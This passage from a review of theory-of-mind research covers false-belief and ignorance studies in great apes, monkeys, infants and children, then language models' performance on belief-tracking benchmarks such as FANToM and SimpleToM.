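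Crockford told Michigan Public that the study was a valuable contribution, though she would have liked more individuals. A study of three bonobos can show that some apes behave this way, but not how common the behaviour is in the species.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence what their partner did, but deny that this required thinking about his ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon whose key lies outside a nearby window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but can see that banging on the window and pointing to the key might help.

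A bonobo could reason in the same way. If its partner knows where the food is, the bonobo expects him to find it and has little need to point. If he doesn't know, a bonobo that attributes ignorance to him thinks he is equally likely to try any of the three cups, while one that has stored nothing about his mind has no idea what he will do. Either bonobo has a better chance of getting the food if it points.

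This objection shows that the experiment does not rule out awareness relations. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether bonobos represent ignorance by checking whether the apes expect an ignorant person to look for information. Another option is to check whether the apes are surprised when such a person finds food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) offers an explanation based on rewards. During familiarisation, the bonobos learned that they didn't need to point when a partner had watched the food being hidden. They may have simply kept not pointing in trials with an informed partner. In the other trials, they got the food only a third of the time if they didn't point, which gave them a reason to point. Tauzin argues that an adequate test must be new to the animals, a requirement he takes from Dennett.

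Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned over the course of the test. This counts against the idea that failures during the test taught them to point, but not against the idea that they had formed a habit during familiarisation. However, the trials with an informed partner differed from familiarisation because they included a barrier and a ten-second delay. To apply the old habit in those trials but not when the barrier was opaque, the bonobos had to notice whether the partner could watch. They could have followed a rule such as "if he watched the hiding, the food will come" without thinking about what he knew.

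Tauzin also has contrary data from a 2020 experiment with colleagues, in which apes had to change how they pointed, without practice, to indicate an object's location. The apes could do this, but did not use the ability to give more relevant information to an ignorant partner. Human infants in a similar study did, including when the partner had a false belief. Tauzin notes that the samples in this work were much larger than three.

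Townrow and Krupenye had already discussed the 2020 findings in their original paper. They argued that their own bonobos were good at pointing and had learned that an informed partner would help. In many other experiments, the person usually knows where the food is, and an ape gets it only by pointing clearly, so it has no reason to consider what the person knows. This could explain why the results differ, but it depends on the familiarisation that Tauzin objects to. A test with new cues to what the partner had seen, introduced after familiarisation, would help settle the disagreement.

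*Reply to Royka and Santos* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) suggests that the bonobos may after all have predicted that an ignorant partner was unlikely to find the food. Townrow and Krupenye think this interpretation best fits other evidence that apes can track beliefs. But they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out Royka and Santos's explanation, and endorse the proposed tests.

The reply also raises the possibility that apes track a wider range of mental states than monkeys do, though not all the evidence about monkeys is negative. It cites a 2020 study by Hayashi and colleagues, which reported that macaques' gaze anticipated what someone with a false belief would do.

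### Looking and helping when someone has a false belief

For many years, studies found no reliable evidence that great apes could pass false-belief tests. In two studies they did worse than chance, as if they expected the other individual to know where the object really was. Horschler and colleagues suggest that the apes may instead have been following misleading social cues, such as how hard a competitor tried to reach a container.

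The results changed when researchers borrowed less demanding tests from work with infants. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a 2016 eye-tracking study by Krupenye, Kano and colleagues. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched videos in which an actor saw an object go into one of two hiding places. Someone then moved or removed the object while the actor was away. When the actor came back and approached the hiding places, the apes tended to look at the one where he should have believed the object was. They had seen the object leave that place, so they were not just looking where they thought it was.

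In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested whether apes could use a false belief to work out what someone wanted. The researchers taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes. A man put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The man either watched the move or was out of the room. He then tugged at the box where he had put the object, failed to open it, and pushed both boxes within the ape's reach.

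If the man had watched the move, he knew that the box he was tugging at was empty, so he presumably wanted it open for some other reason. If he had missed the move, he probably wanted the object, and unlocking the other box would help him. An observer with only a theory of agency would treat the man as knowing that the first box was empty in both cases. The apes chose the box with the object on 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move and on 53.1% when he had watched it, a reliable difference. They got a grape whichever box they unlocked, so they could not have learned the right answer from the rewards.

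The apes might have assumed that anyone who doesn't know where an object is must be looking for it. To test this, the researchers ran a second study with 29 of the same animals. In one condition, the man again missed the move. In the other, he had last seen the object in the assistant's hand, so he had no reason to think it was in either box. The apes chose the box with the object on 72.0% of trials in the first condition and 50.1% in the second.

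This direct comparison of ignorance with false belief is the study's strongest feature. Its weak point is the condition where the man had watched the move. The apes should have helped him open the empty box, but they picked the two boxes about equally often, just as they did when he was ignorant. Horschler and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the apes understood that condition. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes may struggle to see why anyone would want to open an empty box, and note that 16-month-old infants showed the same pattern.

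Both kinds of test have some support from replication. The second helping study repeated the false-belief result, though with apes that had taken part in the first. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and two of their earlier co-authors repeated one condition of the looking test in a new experiment. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and were positive when an ape looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object. Eleven apes new to this condition averaged 0.52, close to the original study's 0.65. Researchers have had more trouble replicating the same condition with humans.

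These results are not fully independent of each other. Several researchers worked on more than one of the studies, and 20 of the apes in the first helping study also took part in the 2016 looking study.

### Rules about behaviour

According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, it was clear by 1997 that great apes could use behavioural cues to predict what others would do. Researchers disagreed about whether the apes also understood the mental states behind the behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk's objection that animals may use only learned regularities also applies to much of the later work. For example, apes could have passed the 2016 looking test by using the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

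The same rule would explain all three results in the helping studies. When the man tugged at the box where he had last seen the object, an ape using the rule would take him to be searching for it. If he had watched the object go into the other box, or had last seen it in someone's hand, the rule would not explain why he was tugging at this box, and the ape would have no basis for inferring what he wanted. This would also explain the puzzling result that apes did not help the informed man open the empty box.

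But the rule fails for Kaminski's chimpanzees. After the lift, the food was back in the bucket where the rival had last seen it, so by this rule the chimpanzees should have expected the rival to go there. The macaques should also have expected a correct search after the fruit returned to its box. A sceptic could propose another rule for these cases, such as "others find food only if they saw the last thing that happened to it". But an ape using that rule would not know where to look when the actor in the video comes back.

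In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a design that addresses the objection more directly. An animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through a new pair of goggles or a new barrier, then watches someone else use the same object. The other's behaviour looks the same whether or not they can see, so the animal can't use rules about visible behaviour to predict what they will do next.

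Chimpanzees have had mixed results on tests of whether they understand what others can see. They did not beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask, nor were they better at following that person's gaze. But when competing for food, they preferred to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than an identical-looking one they had previously seen through.

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action in a false-belief test* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined this design with the looking test. For about five minutes, apes saw a person hold food and other objects behind a white barrier. One group's barrier was see-through from close up and the other's was opaque, but the two looked the same from a distance.

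The next day, after a short reminder, both groups watched the same video. An actor saw a character called Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, giving no sign of which one he would choose.

Apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object. Apes that had seen through the barrier showed no reliable preference, as one would expect if they thought the actor had watched the object disappear. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable (p = 0.033). Both groups had paid similar attention to the object's movements, so the apes with the opaque barrier had not simply noticed more of what happened.

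The evidence is still fairly limited. Of the 47 apes, 17 looked at neither box during the six seconds, so they provided no data. The apes' first looks showed no effect. Among apes with experience of the opaque barrier, seven looked first at the expected box and six at the other.

A simple rule about where people last saw things cannot explain the experiment's result unless the apes also used their own experience to work out what the actor could see. A sceptic can still say that they learned which barriers block a line of sight and applied a rule about people whose line of sight is clear. That would require them to understand the geometry of seeing but nothing about inner experience. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cite a study of chimpanzees gesturing to people in mirrors as evidence against it. In a mirror, a person can see an animal without looking straight at it.

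The apes may also have tracked only where the actor last encountered the object, which Butterfill and Apperly call registration. Registration is meant to account only for mistakes about where an object is, so Kano and colleagues suggest testing whether apes can anticipate a mistake about *what* it is.

None of these accounts easily explains both Kaminski's result and the looking tests. Awareness relations explain why chimpanzees misjudged a rival who had missed the lift, but if the link breaks when an object moves unseen, apes should not expect the actor to search anywhere in particular. Registration and belief attribution can explain the apes' expectations of the actor, but both imply that chimpanzees should expect a rival who missed the lift to still go to the right bucket. Horschler and colleagues recommend testing apes on a looking task like the one they used with macaques. If apes still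 expected a correct search after the fruit had left its box and returned, the difference between apes and monkeys would be much clearer, and Kaminski's result would need another explanation.

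## What infants and children understand about missing information

A monkey that looks for the same length of time whichever box someone opens may think that the person is ignorant, or may have stored nothing about what the person knows. This is easier to settle with children because researchers can ask them. A child who reliably answers "no" to the question "Does Jill know where her toy is?" must have some way of representing that Jill doesn't know. Even so, Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) point out that most research on how people come to understand minds has focused on beliefs rather than knowledge.

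### The order in which children pass

The article on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a set of tasks that Wellman and Liu devised in 2004. Studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe found a consistent order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest:

1. *Diverse desires.* People can want different things, so a partner may prefer carrots even if the child prefers grapes.
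2. *Diverse beliefs.* People can have different beliefs about the same situation.
3. *Knowledge access.* Someone can be ignorant of something, like the partner who saw neither box being filled.
4. *False belief.* Someone can believe something untrue, like the partner who missed the swap.
5. *Hidden emotion.* Someone can feel one way and look another.

In China, Japan and Singapore, the second and third steps are reversed, so children understand ignorance before they understand that beliefs can differ. The encyclopedia links this to upbringing, since Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. In both orders, children understand desires first and ignorance before false belief, which fits Premack and Woodruff's guess that children would infer motives before knowledge. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive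 Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites a 1986 study by Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner among the earlier evidence that children distinguish knowledge from ignorance before they understand how others misrepresent the world.

This order doesn't prove that children build the idea of a false belief out of the idea of ignorance, because the false-belief question may just be harder to answer. A child must set aside the toy's real location to say where Jill will look, but can say that Jill doesn't know where it is without naming a place.

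Three-year-olds consistently give the wrong answer on false-belief tests, rather than guessing. If Jill puts her toy in a drawer and someone moves it to a cupboard while she is away, three-year-olds say she will look in the cupboard. An observer with only a theory of agency would make the same prediction. Across the world, children go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years, though the age varies somewhat between communities.

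Conversation seems to affect when children reach theory-of-mind milestones. Deaf children reach them in the same order as hearing children, but those with hearing parents often don't reach the preschool milestones until adolescence. According to the encyclopedia, this is because they miss what their parents say about other people's thoughts and feelings. The delay is shrinking as more deaf children receive cochlear implants very early.

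Evidence from autistic children has become harder to interpret since Leslie suggested that autism specifically impairs the attribution of attitudes. In the original Sally-Anne experiment, autistic children tended to point to where the marble really was, unlike neurotypical children and children with Down's syndrome. But as Zimmer reports, at least some autistic children passed in every study of this kind, and many studies find that autistic adults do as well as others on tests that ask about mental states. A 2019 review by Gernsbacher and Yergeau found that influential results had failed to replicate and that different theory-of-mind tests gave inconsistent results. A general inability to attribute beliefs is therefore a poor explanation of the social difficulties that autistic people report.

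### Right answers from a simpler rule

Researchers have long given young children a true-belief version of the false-belief test as a control. The character watches the object move, so a child who answers wrongly has probably not followed the story. Children under four usually pass this version, but several laboratories have found that children begin to fail it once they start to pass the false-belief test. They predict that the character will search the old place, although she saw the object leave it, and they don't answer correctly again until about eight to ten.

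William Fabricius and colleagues think these mistakes show how four- to six-year-olds pass the false-belief test. On their account, these children don't yet have a concept of belief and instead use *perceptual access reasoning*. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe it as two rules. The first is that people who see something know about it and people who don't see it don't know. The second is that people who know act correctly and people who don't know act incorrectly.

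The rules work when the partner missed the swap. The partner didn't see the grape move, so they don't know where it is and will open the wrong box, B. The rules can fail when the partner watches the swap, goes out for a moment and comes back. The boxes are shut, so the partner can't see the grape. A child who starts the reasoning again from this new scene will conclude that the partner doesn't know where the grape is and will open the wrong box. Most true-belief stories include such an exit and return, to match the false-belief story.

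*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes perceptual access reasoning as involving no attribution of mental states such as desires or beliefs. A child who uses it does consider what the partner has missed, and so has gone beyond a theory of agency. But the child treats ignorance as error. The partner who saw nothing has an even chance of finding the grape, yet the child would confidently predict failure.

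Rakoczy and others offer a different explanation, which is that the true-belief question is strange. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks...*, point out that people don't normally discuss someone's view of a situation unless that person might be wrong. When everyone has watched the object move, a child who understands this may suspect a trick and look for another answer. Younger children take the question literally and get it right.

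Earlier experiments gave this explanation some support. Children had no trouble when the task used no words or when the experimenter introduced the question as a "baby question". They also did much better when the story included a second character with a false belief, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask what each character thought.

Schidelko and Rakoczy tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In a video, a cat watched a flower move from one box to another. Some children got a version with three features that Fabricius and colleagues expect to trigger perceptual access reasoning: the cat left and came back after the move, nobody reminded the child that the cat had seen it, and the experimenter asked where the cat would look "first". The other children got a version without these features. Separately, the researchers varied whether the story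 also included a cow that had missed the move.

The main analysis covered the 117 children who had already passed an ordinary false-belief test. When the story had all three features and no cow, they answered only 20% of the true-belief questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They did better than chance in each of the other three versions, so the factors proposed by both explanations affected the children's answers.

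The version with the three features and the cow is more informative. A child using perceptual access reasoning should expect both animals to search in the wrong place, because the cow missed the move and the cat can't see the flower when she returns. A child who reasons only from where the flower is should expect both to search in the right place. Neither strategy gives the correct answer for both animals, but children answered correctly about both more often than chance. Children who answered correctly about one animal also tended to answer correctly about the other, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.44 in the two trials after controlling for age, whereas perceptual access reasoning predicts a negative correlation.

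In a 2026 commentary, Fabricius replied that the older children in the sample could have produced this result. In his reanalysis, seven-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.90 on this version, but four-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.55, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, objected that he included children who had failed the first false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, they found that at least 75% of answers were correct at every age.

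They are right to count only the children who pass false-belief tests, because the dispute is over how those children pass. But only about ten children of each age saw this version, and fewer of the youngest had passed the first test, so the figure for four-year-olds comes from very few children. They also acknowledge that their analysis of this version was exploratory.

Fabricius could also object that a story contrasting the cat with a cow that missed the move might remind children of what the cat saw, even if the experimenter never does. His account allows that such a reminder can stop children from starting the reasoning again. If the story has this effect, the children's success would fit his account, but the account would then be hard to test.

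A third box would help show whether children attribute a false belief or just follow a rule that ignorance leads to error. A child who attributes a false belief should expect the partner who missed the swap to open the box where the partner last saw the grape, but a child who follows the rule has no reason to choose between the two boxes without the grape. Another test is to ask about someone who has seen nothing, since only the rule predicts that this person will make a mistake. In 2009, Friedman and Petrashek argued that children do not follow the rule.

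Rakoczy and Schidelko suggest, as a compromise, that children might have the concept of belief from about four but still sometimes fall back on the simpler rules. This would explain why both sets of changes to the story helped, without implying that six-year-olds can't think about beliefs.

### Before children can answer questions

Much younger children respond to what an adult has missed. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment by Tomasello and Haberl in which one-year-olds saw three toys, one of them while an adult was away. The adult then looked towards the toys and asked excitedly for one. Twelve-month-olds chose the toy that was new to the adult, although all three were equally familiar to the children.

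MacPherson and Moore made the task harder by adding a toy that was new to the infant but not to the adult. Thirteen-month-olds now gave the adult the toy that was new to the infants themselves, while nineteen-month-olds gave the one that was new to the adult. The younger infants may therefore have succeeded in the first experiment because they had no favourite of their own to distract them.

These results are harder to explain with awareness relations than the monkeys' looking times are. An infant who stores links only between the adult and each familiar toy has no expectation about the new toy. To choose it, the infant must use the fact that its link is missing. The infant could do this without a full concept of ignorance, by assuming that people don't get excited about things they have already seen and ruling out the familiar toys.

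Infants can also recognize that another person can see something they cannot. In an experiment described by Baillargeon and colleagues, a person watched an experimenter put a transparent cover over one toy and an opaque cover over an identical one. A small screen then hid the transparent cover from the infants, so they could see neither toy. Sixteen-month-olds still expected the person to reach for the toy under the transparent cover, which she could see.

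Language provides another sign of early understanding. Zimmer and colleagues measured where children looked to test their understanding of the verbs "know" and "think" in 199 children aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. Even the younger group distinguished the two verbs and preferred the certainty of "know". On tests that require a spoken answer, children don't usually distinguish them until four or five.

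The evidence that infants understand *false* beliefs is more disputed. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place before it moved in her absence. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* reports that the infants looked longer when she searched the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Some researchers accept that the infants predicted her search but think they used something simpler than a concept of belief.

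In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to where someone with a false belief would search. Other researchers have since struggled to reproduce such findings. A 2018 survey by Kulke and Rakoczy, which Zimmer cites, covered 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind. Failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes for every method.

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* describes one of the most informative failed replications, partly because some of the original researchers took part. The 160 children, aged 25 months, showed no sign of anticipating actions based on a false belief. But only 54% of otherwise eligible children correctly anticipated what the person would do in a more basic warm-up trial. Children who don't anticipate actions at all can't show what they expect a mistaken person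 to do, so the study casts more doubt on the method than on children's understanding of false beliefs.

In some other failed replications, children anticipated correctly when someone had a true belief but looked at random when the belief was false. A child who distinguishes people who know from people who don't would do this, but the awareness relations account predicts the same pattern. Royka and colleagues suggest that infants, like macaques, may make no prediction about what a person will do once a scene changes out of that person's view. Infants who look equally long at two boxes could therefore be expecting a guess or nothing in particular. The test Royka and colleagues used with monkeys, in which a mistaken person reached into a third box that had never held the fruit, could also show which is true of infants.

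Some positive evidence comes from tasks that don't require children to predict where someone will search. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location prevented a good outcome. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an earlier study in which children could move a mat to where they expected a character to arrive. The children distinguished false from true beliefs more often than expected by chance in where they moved the mat and where they looked, but not in their spoken answers. However, 24 of the 47 children failed the mat task, moving the mat to the box that held the object whether the character's belief was true or false.

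### Knowledge and ignorance in 47 laboratories

ManyBabies 2 is a collaboration between researchers who had reported successes with infants and others who had reported failures. They began with the simpler question of whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The journal *Child Development* accepted the study's plan in advance, but in February 2026 the results were still an unrefereed preprint.

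Zimmer and her colleagues, whose full manuscript is in her dissertation, showed participants a cartoon in which a bear chased a mouse. The mouse ran into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two exits and hid in the box beside that exit. The bear then entered the tunnel. In four warm-up trials, the bear always came out on the mouse's side, and the researchers recorded whether participants looked at that exit before he appeared.

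In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In one condition, the bear watched both moves and knew where the mouse was. In the other, he turned away after the mouse entered the tunnel and came back when it was in the second box, so he didn't know where it was. When the bear entered the tunnel, the picture froze for four seconds. Participants who kept track of what the bear knew should have looked less at the mouse's exit when he didn't know where the mouse was.

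The main analysis used each participant's first test trial. The table shows the percentage of looking time that went to the exit on the mouse's side, calculated from the study's fitted models. Looking equally at both exits would give 50%.

| | Last warm-up trial | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |
| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |

Adults looked less at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant than when it was knowledgeable, as the researchers had predicted, but toddlers looked more. The toddlers' data were about 21 times as likely under a model in which they treated the two cases differently as under one in which they did not. Their first looks gave much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 2.4.

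If the toddlers had assumed that the bear knew what they knew, the two figures should have been about the same. So a theory of agency explains why they looked at the mouse's exit in both cases, but not why they did so more when the bear was ignorant. Neither the toddlers' exact age nor how well they had anticipated the bear in the warm-up trials made a clear difference.

The researchers suggest several explanations. When the bear was ignorant, more time passed after the mouse first hid, so the toddlers may have half forgotten the first box. They may have lost interest when the bear watched the mouse hide again, as he had in every warm-up trial. The bear's back stayed in view while he was turned away, and the toddlers may not have realised that he couldn't see. Or they may have expected the mouse to give the bear a signal so that the game could continue, in which case they were thinking about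 both animals' minds.

Alternatively, the toddlers may not have been able to follow both animals at once. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between it and the bear about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers only about 1.3 times. A toddler who doesn't check whether the bear is watching can't know what the bear has seen. But toddlers who checked more often were no better at anticipating what the bear would do, and poor attention alone wouldn't reverse the expected result.

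The study therefore counts against the claim that toddlers readily use what others know to anticipate their actions, at least in scenes this complicated. It is weak evidence that they can't, given how toddlers respond when an adult asks for a toy. The researchers plan to test simpler scenes before testing children on false beliefs. In one proposed scene, the bear would stay in place and something would block his view.

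### Adults and the curse of knowledge

Even adults can let their own knowledge affect their judgement of what others know, an error psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. An observer who knows that the grape is in box A might think that a partner who saw nothing is likely to open A, when the chance is one in two. The 13-month-olds who offered an adult the toy that was new to themselves made a similar egocentric mistake, as do three-year-olds who predict that Jill will go straight to the cupboard.

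The ManyBabies researchers expected that participants might be drawn to look towards the mouse even when the bear didn't know where it was. Among adults, any such pull was too weak to decide where they looked. According to the models in Zimmer, about 62% of adults' first looks went to the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 40% when he didn't. Adults also used what they had noticed about the bear. Each extra glance between the two animals was associated with about five percentage points more looking at the mouse's exit when the bear could see the mouse change boxes, but made almost no difference when he couldn't.

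But the adults made a different mistake. An ignorant bear was equally likely to come out of either exit, so they should have divided their looks about evenly, but they spent 62% of the time looking at the exit beside the empty box. Some may have forgotten when the bear turned away and thought he had seen the mouse go into that box, which would give him a false belief. Others may have expected him to go wrong because he didn't know, as a child who uses perceptual access reasoning would. Because there were only two exits, the results fit both explanations.

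If the second explanation is right, a five-year-old who treats ignorance as error need not lack a concept of belief, because adults have the concept and do the same when they look quickly. That would favour Rakoczy and Schidelko's compromise. However, the adults only watched a cartoon, and might have answered correctly if asked where the bear would go.

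## Whether language models track what others cannot know

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers usually test how well it handles other minds by giving it a story and asking about a character. The story includes facts the character never learned. In a story about the partner who missed the swap, the model reads both where the partner last saw the grape and where the grape is now. To say where the partner will look, it has to set aside the grape's actual location.

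A person who watches the swap faces the same difficulty, but a model also has ways to get the right answer without considering what the partner saw. Its training text includes many false-belief stories, so it may repeat the usual answer. The wording of a story can also reveal the answer. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) point out in *FANToM* that written stories often state outright that a character didn't see something and therefore doesn't know it, which people rarely say in real life.

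*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early dispute about whether models were relying on familiar stories. To prevent memorised answers, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman took the story of a popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn and no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many original stories but failed altered ones like this. Kosinski's 2024 paper partly meets the objection, because he counted a task as solved only if the model also answered matched true-belief versions correctly.

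### Who saw what, and what they therefore believe

A model could fail a false-belief test because it loses track of who saw what, or because it doesn't infer what each character believes as a result. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately. It used short stories about people moving objects between containers, and recorded which characters had perceived the event in each sentence. It did the same for conversations from FANToM.

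Eight models had to list who perceived each piece of information. They were right 78% of the time on average for the stories and 93% for the conversations, and most did about equally well whether or not a character ended up with a false belief. Giving the models the correct lists hardly helped them say what a character believed, though it should have made that task much easier.

Removing text did help. A simple program deleted every sentence about something the character had not perceived, and the model answered from what was left. The table shows how often five models correctly answered false-belief questions about the stories.

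| Model | Whole story, with a list of who perceived each sentence | Only the sentences the character perceived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. The table supports this, but the high scores on the right are not evidence of theory of mind in the narrow sense, because once the program has deleted what the character missed, the model and the character have the same information. A theory of agency is then enough to answer correctly.

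Given the whole story and no extra help, GPT-4o answered 90% of false-belief questions correctly but, oddly, only 64% of true-belief ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 45%. Children who fail true-belief tests may do so because the question seems strange. Models might likewise treat the question as a hint that the character is wrong. A test with only false-belief stories would have made these two models look better than they were.

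### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

FANToM contains 256 small-talk conversations that people join and leave. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while her friends discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is when she comes back, and the correct answer is that she doesn't know. This tests whether a model can attribute ignorance, rather than a false belief like that of the partner who missed the swap.

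Kim and colleagues ask about each missed fact in six ways. The model describes what Kailey believes in its own words and chooses between two answers about her belief. It lists everyone who could answer the question about the breed and everyone who knows that the dog is a golden retriever, and also answers yes or no for each person on both points. All six answers depend on who was present at the time, so a model that keeps track of who was present should get them all right. The researchers also made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so that a model relying on matching words would choose incorrectly.

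GPT-4 had the best result without extra training. In June 2023, it answered the whole set of questions about a fact correctly in 26.6% of cases, even when told to reason step by step. When the researchers ran the same version again in October, it scored 14.8%. Computer science students got 87.5% of 32 sets right. These scores leave out the free-form question. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions because their lists already implied the answers. This gave them fewer chances to contradict themselves, but it can't explain such a large difference.

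In June, GPT-4 also did well on the yes-or-no questions alone, scoring 86 and 90 out of 100 on the two kinds without step-by-step reasoning. Kim and colleagues use the term *illusory* theory of mind for a model that answers correctly in one format but fails in another that needs the same reasoning. The errors support this description. When models listed who knew something, they more often included people who had been away than left out people who had been there. Telling them to reason step by step reduced the wrong inclusions but, for most models, increased the omissions, so part of the improvement may have come from models calling people ignorant more readily.

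The researchers also trained a smaller model on some of the conversations and tested it on new topics. It did about as well as people on individual types of question, but answered only 53.7% of full sets correctly. Jung and colleagues also tried their program on this test. GPT-4o worked out who heard each remark, the program deleted what the absent person missed, and GPT-4o's score on complete sets of false-belief questions rose from 2% to 57%. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but asking the same thing in several ways is still a good check on newer models.

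### How a model links characters to what they can see

Test answers alone can't show whether a model used a character's access to information or took a shortcut. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama models as the models read very short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds.

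On this account, the model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their marks to look back to where they are stored together, which gives it the position of the right drink. It then looks back again to fetch the word "beer".

If the story says that Carla could see Bob, the model also creates a mark for that relation. It uses the mark to look up what Bob did and adds this to what it stores about Carla. By default, the model attaches a fact to the character involved in it. If the story says that another character could see the first, the model attaches the fact to that character too. This is close to Butterfill and Apperly's registration, which links a person, an object and a place.

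To test the account, the researchers ran a model on two stories and copied a small part of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If that part contains only a drink's position, the model should name the drink in that position in the second story, not the drink from the first. Interventions like this changed the answers as the account predicted.

This is better evidence than a test score, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only memorised answers to respond to such precise changes. It shows that a language model can use information about who saw what, at least in stories that state plainly whether one character can see another. The evidence doesn't cover cases where the model has to infer that someone can't see inside a can.

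### When the false belief is the user's

A user may also believe something false and tell it to the model. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about what people believe, what they know and what is true. In some questions, the user says they believe something and then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

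GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of questions about a user's belief when the belief was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models often corrected the false belief instead of answering the question about it. They did much better with other people's false beliefs, on which newer models averaged 95%, compared with 62.6% for the user's.

These models may fail because developers train them to correct users who get something wrong, and this habit interferes when a user asks only about their own belief. That explanation is more likely than a simple inability to separate a belief from the facts, which should have made the models fail in both cases. A reply can acknowledge the belief and still correct it, as in "yes, you believe that, but it isn't true." Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models did not reliably treat knowledge as factive, meaning that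 only true things can be known.

### Saying that Mary doesn't know

A model that can state what someone doesn't know may still ignore it when predicting what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. It then answers three questions:

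- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. The table gives results for some of the 21 models in the latest version of the study. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on every question.

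| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is too far below chance to come from guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, although it said that she didn't when asked directly. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they predict that someone will look where a toy really is. Later models in the table are not always better, since GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview on both of the harder questions. Gu and colleagues report that people answer more consistently across the three questions.

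In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but did not address how the neighbour could know.

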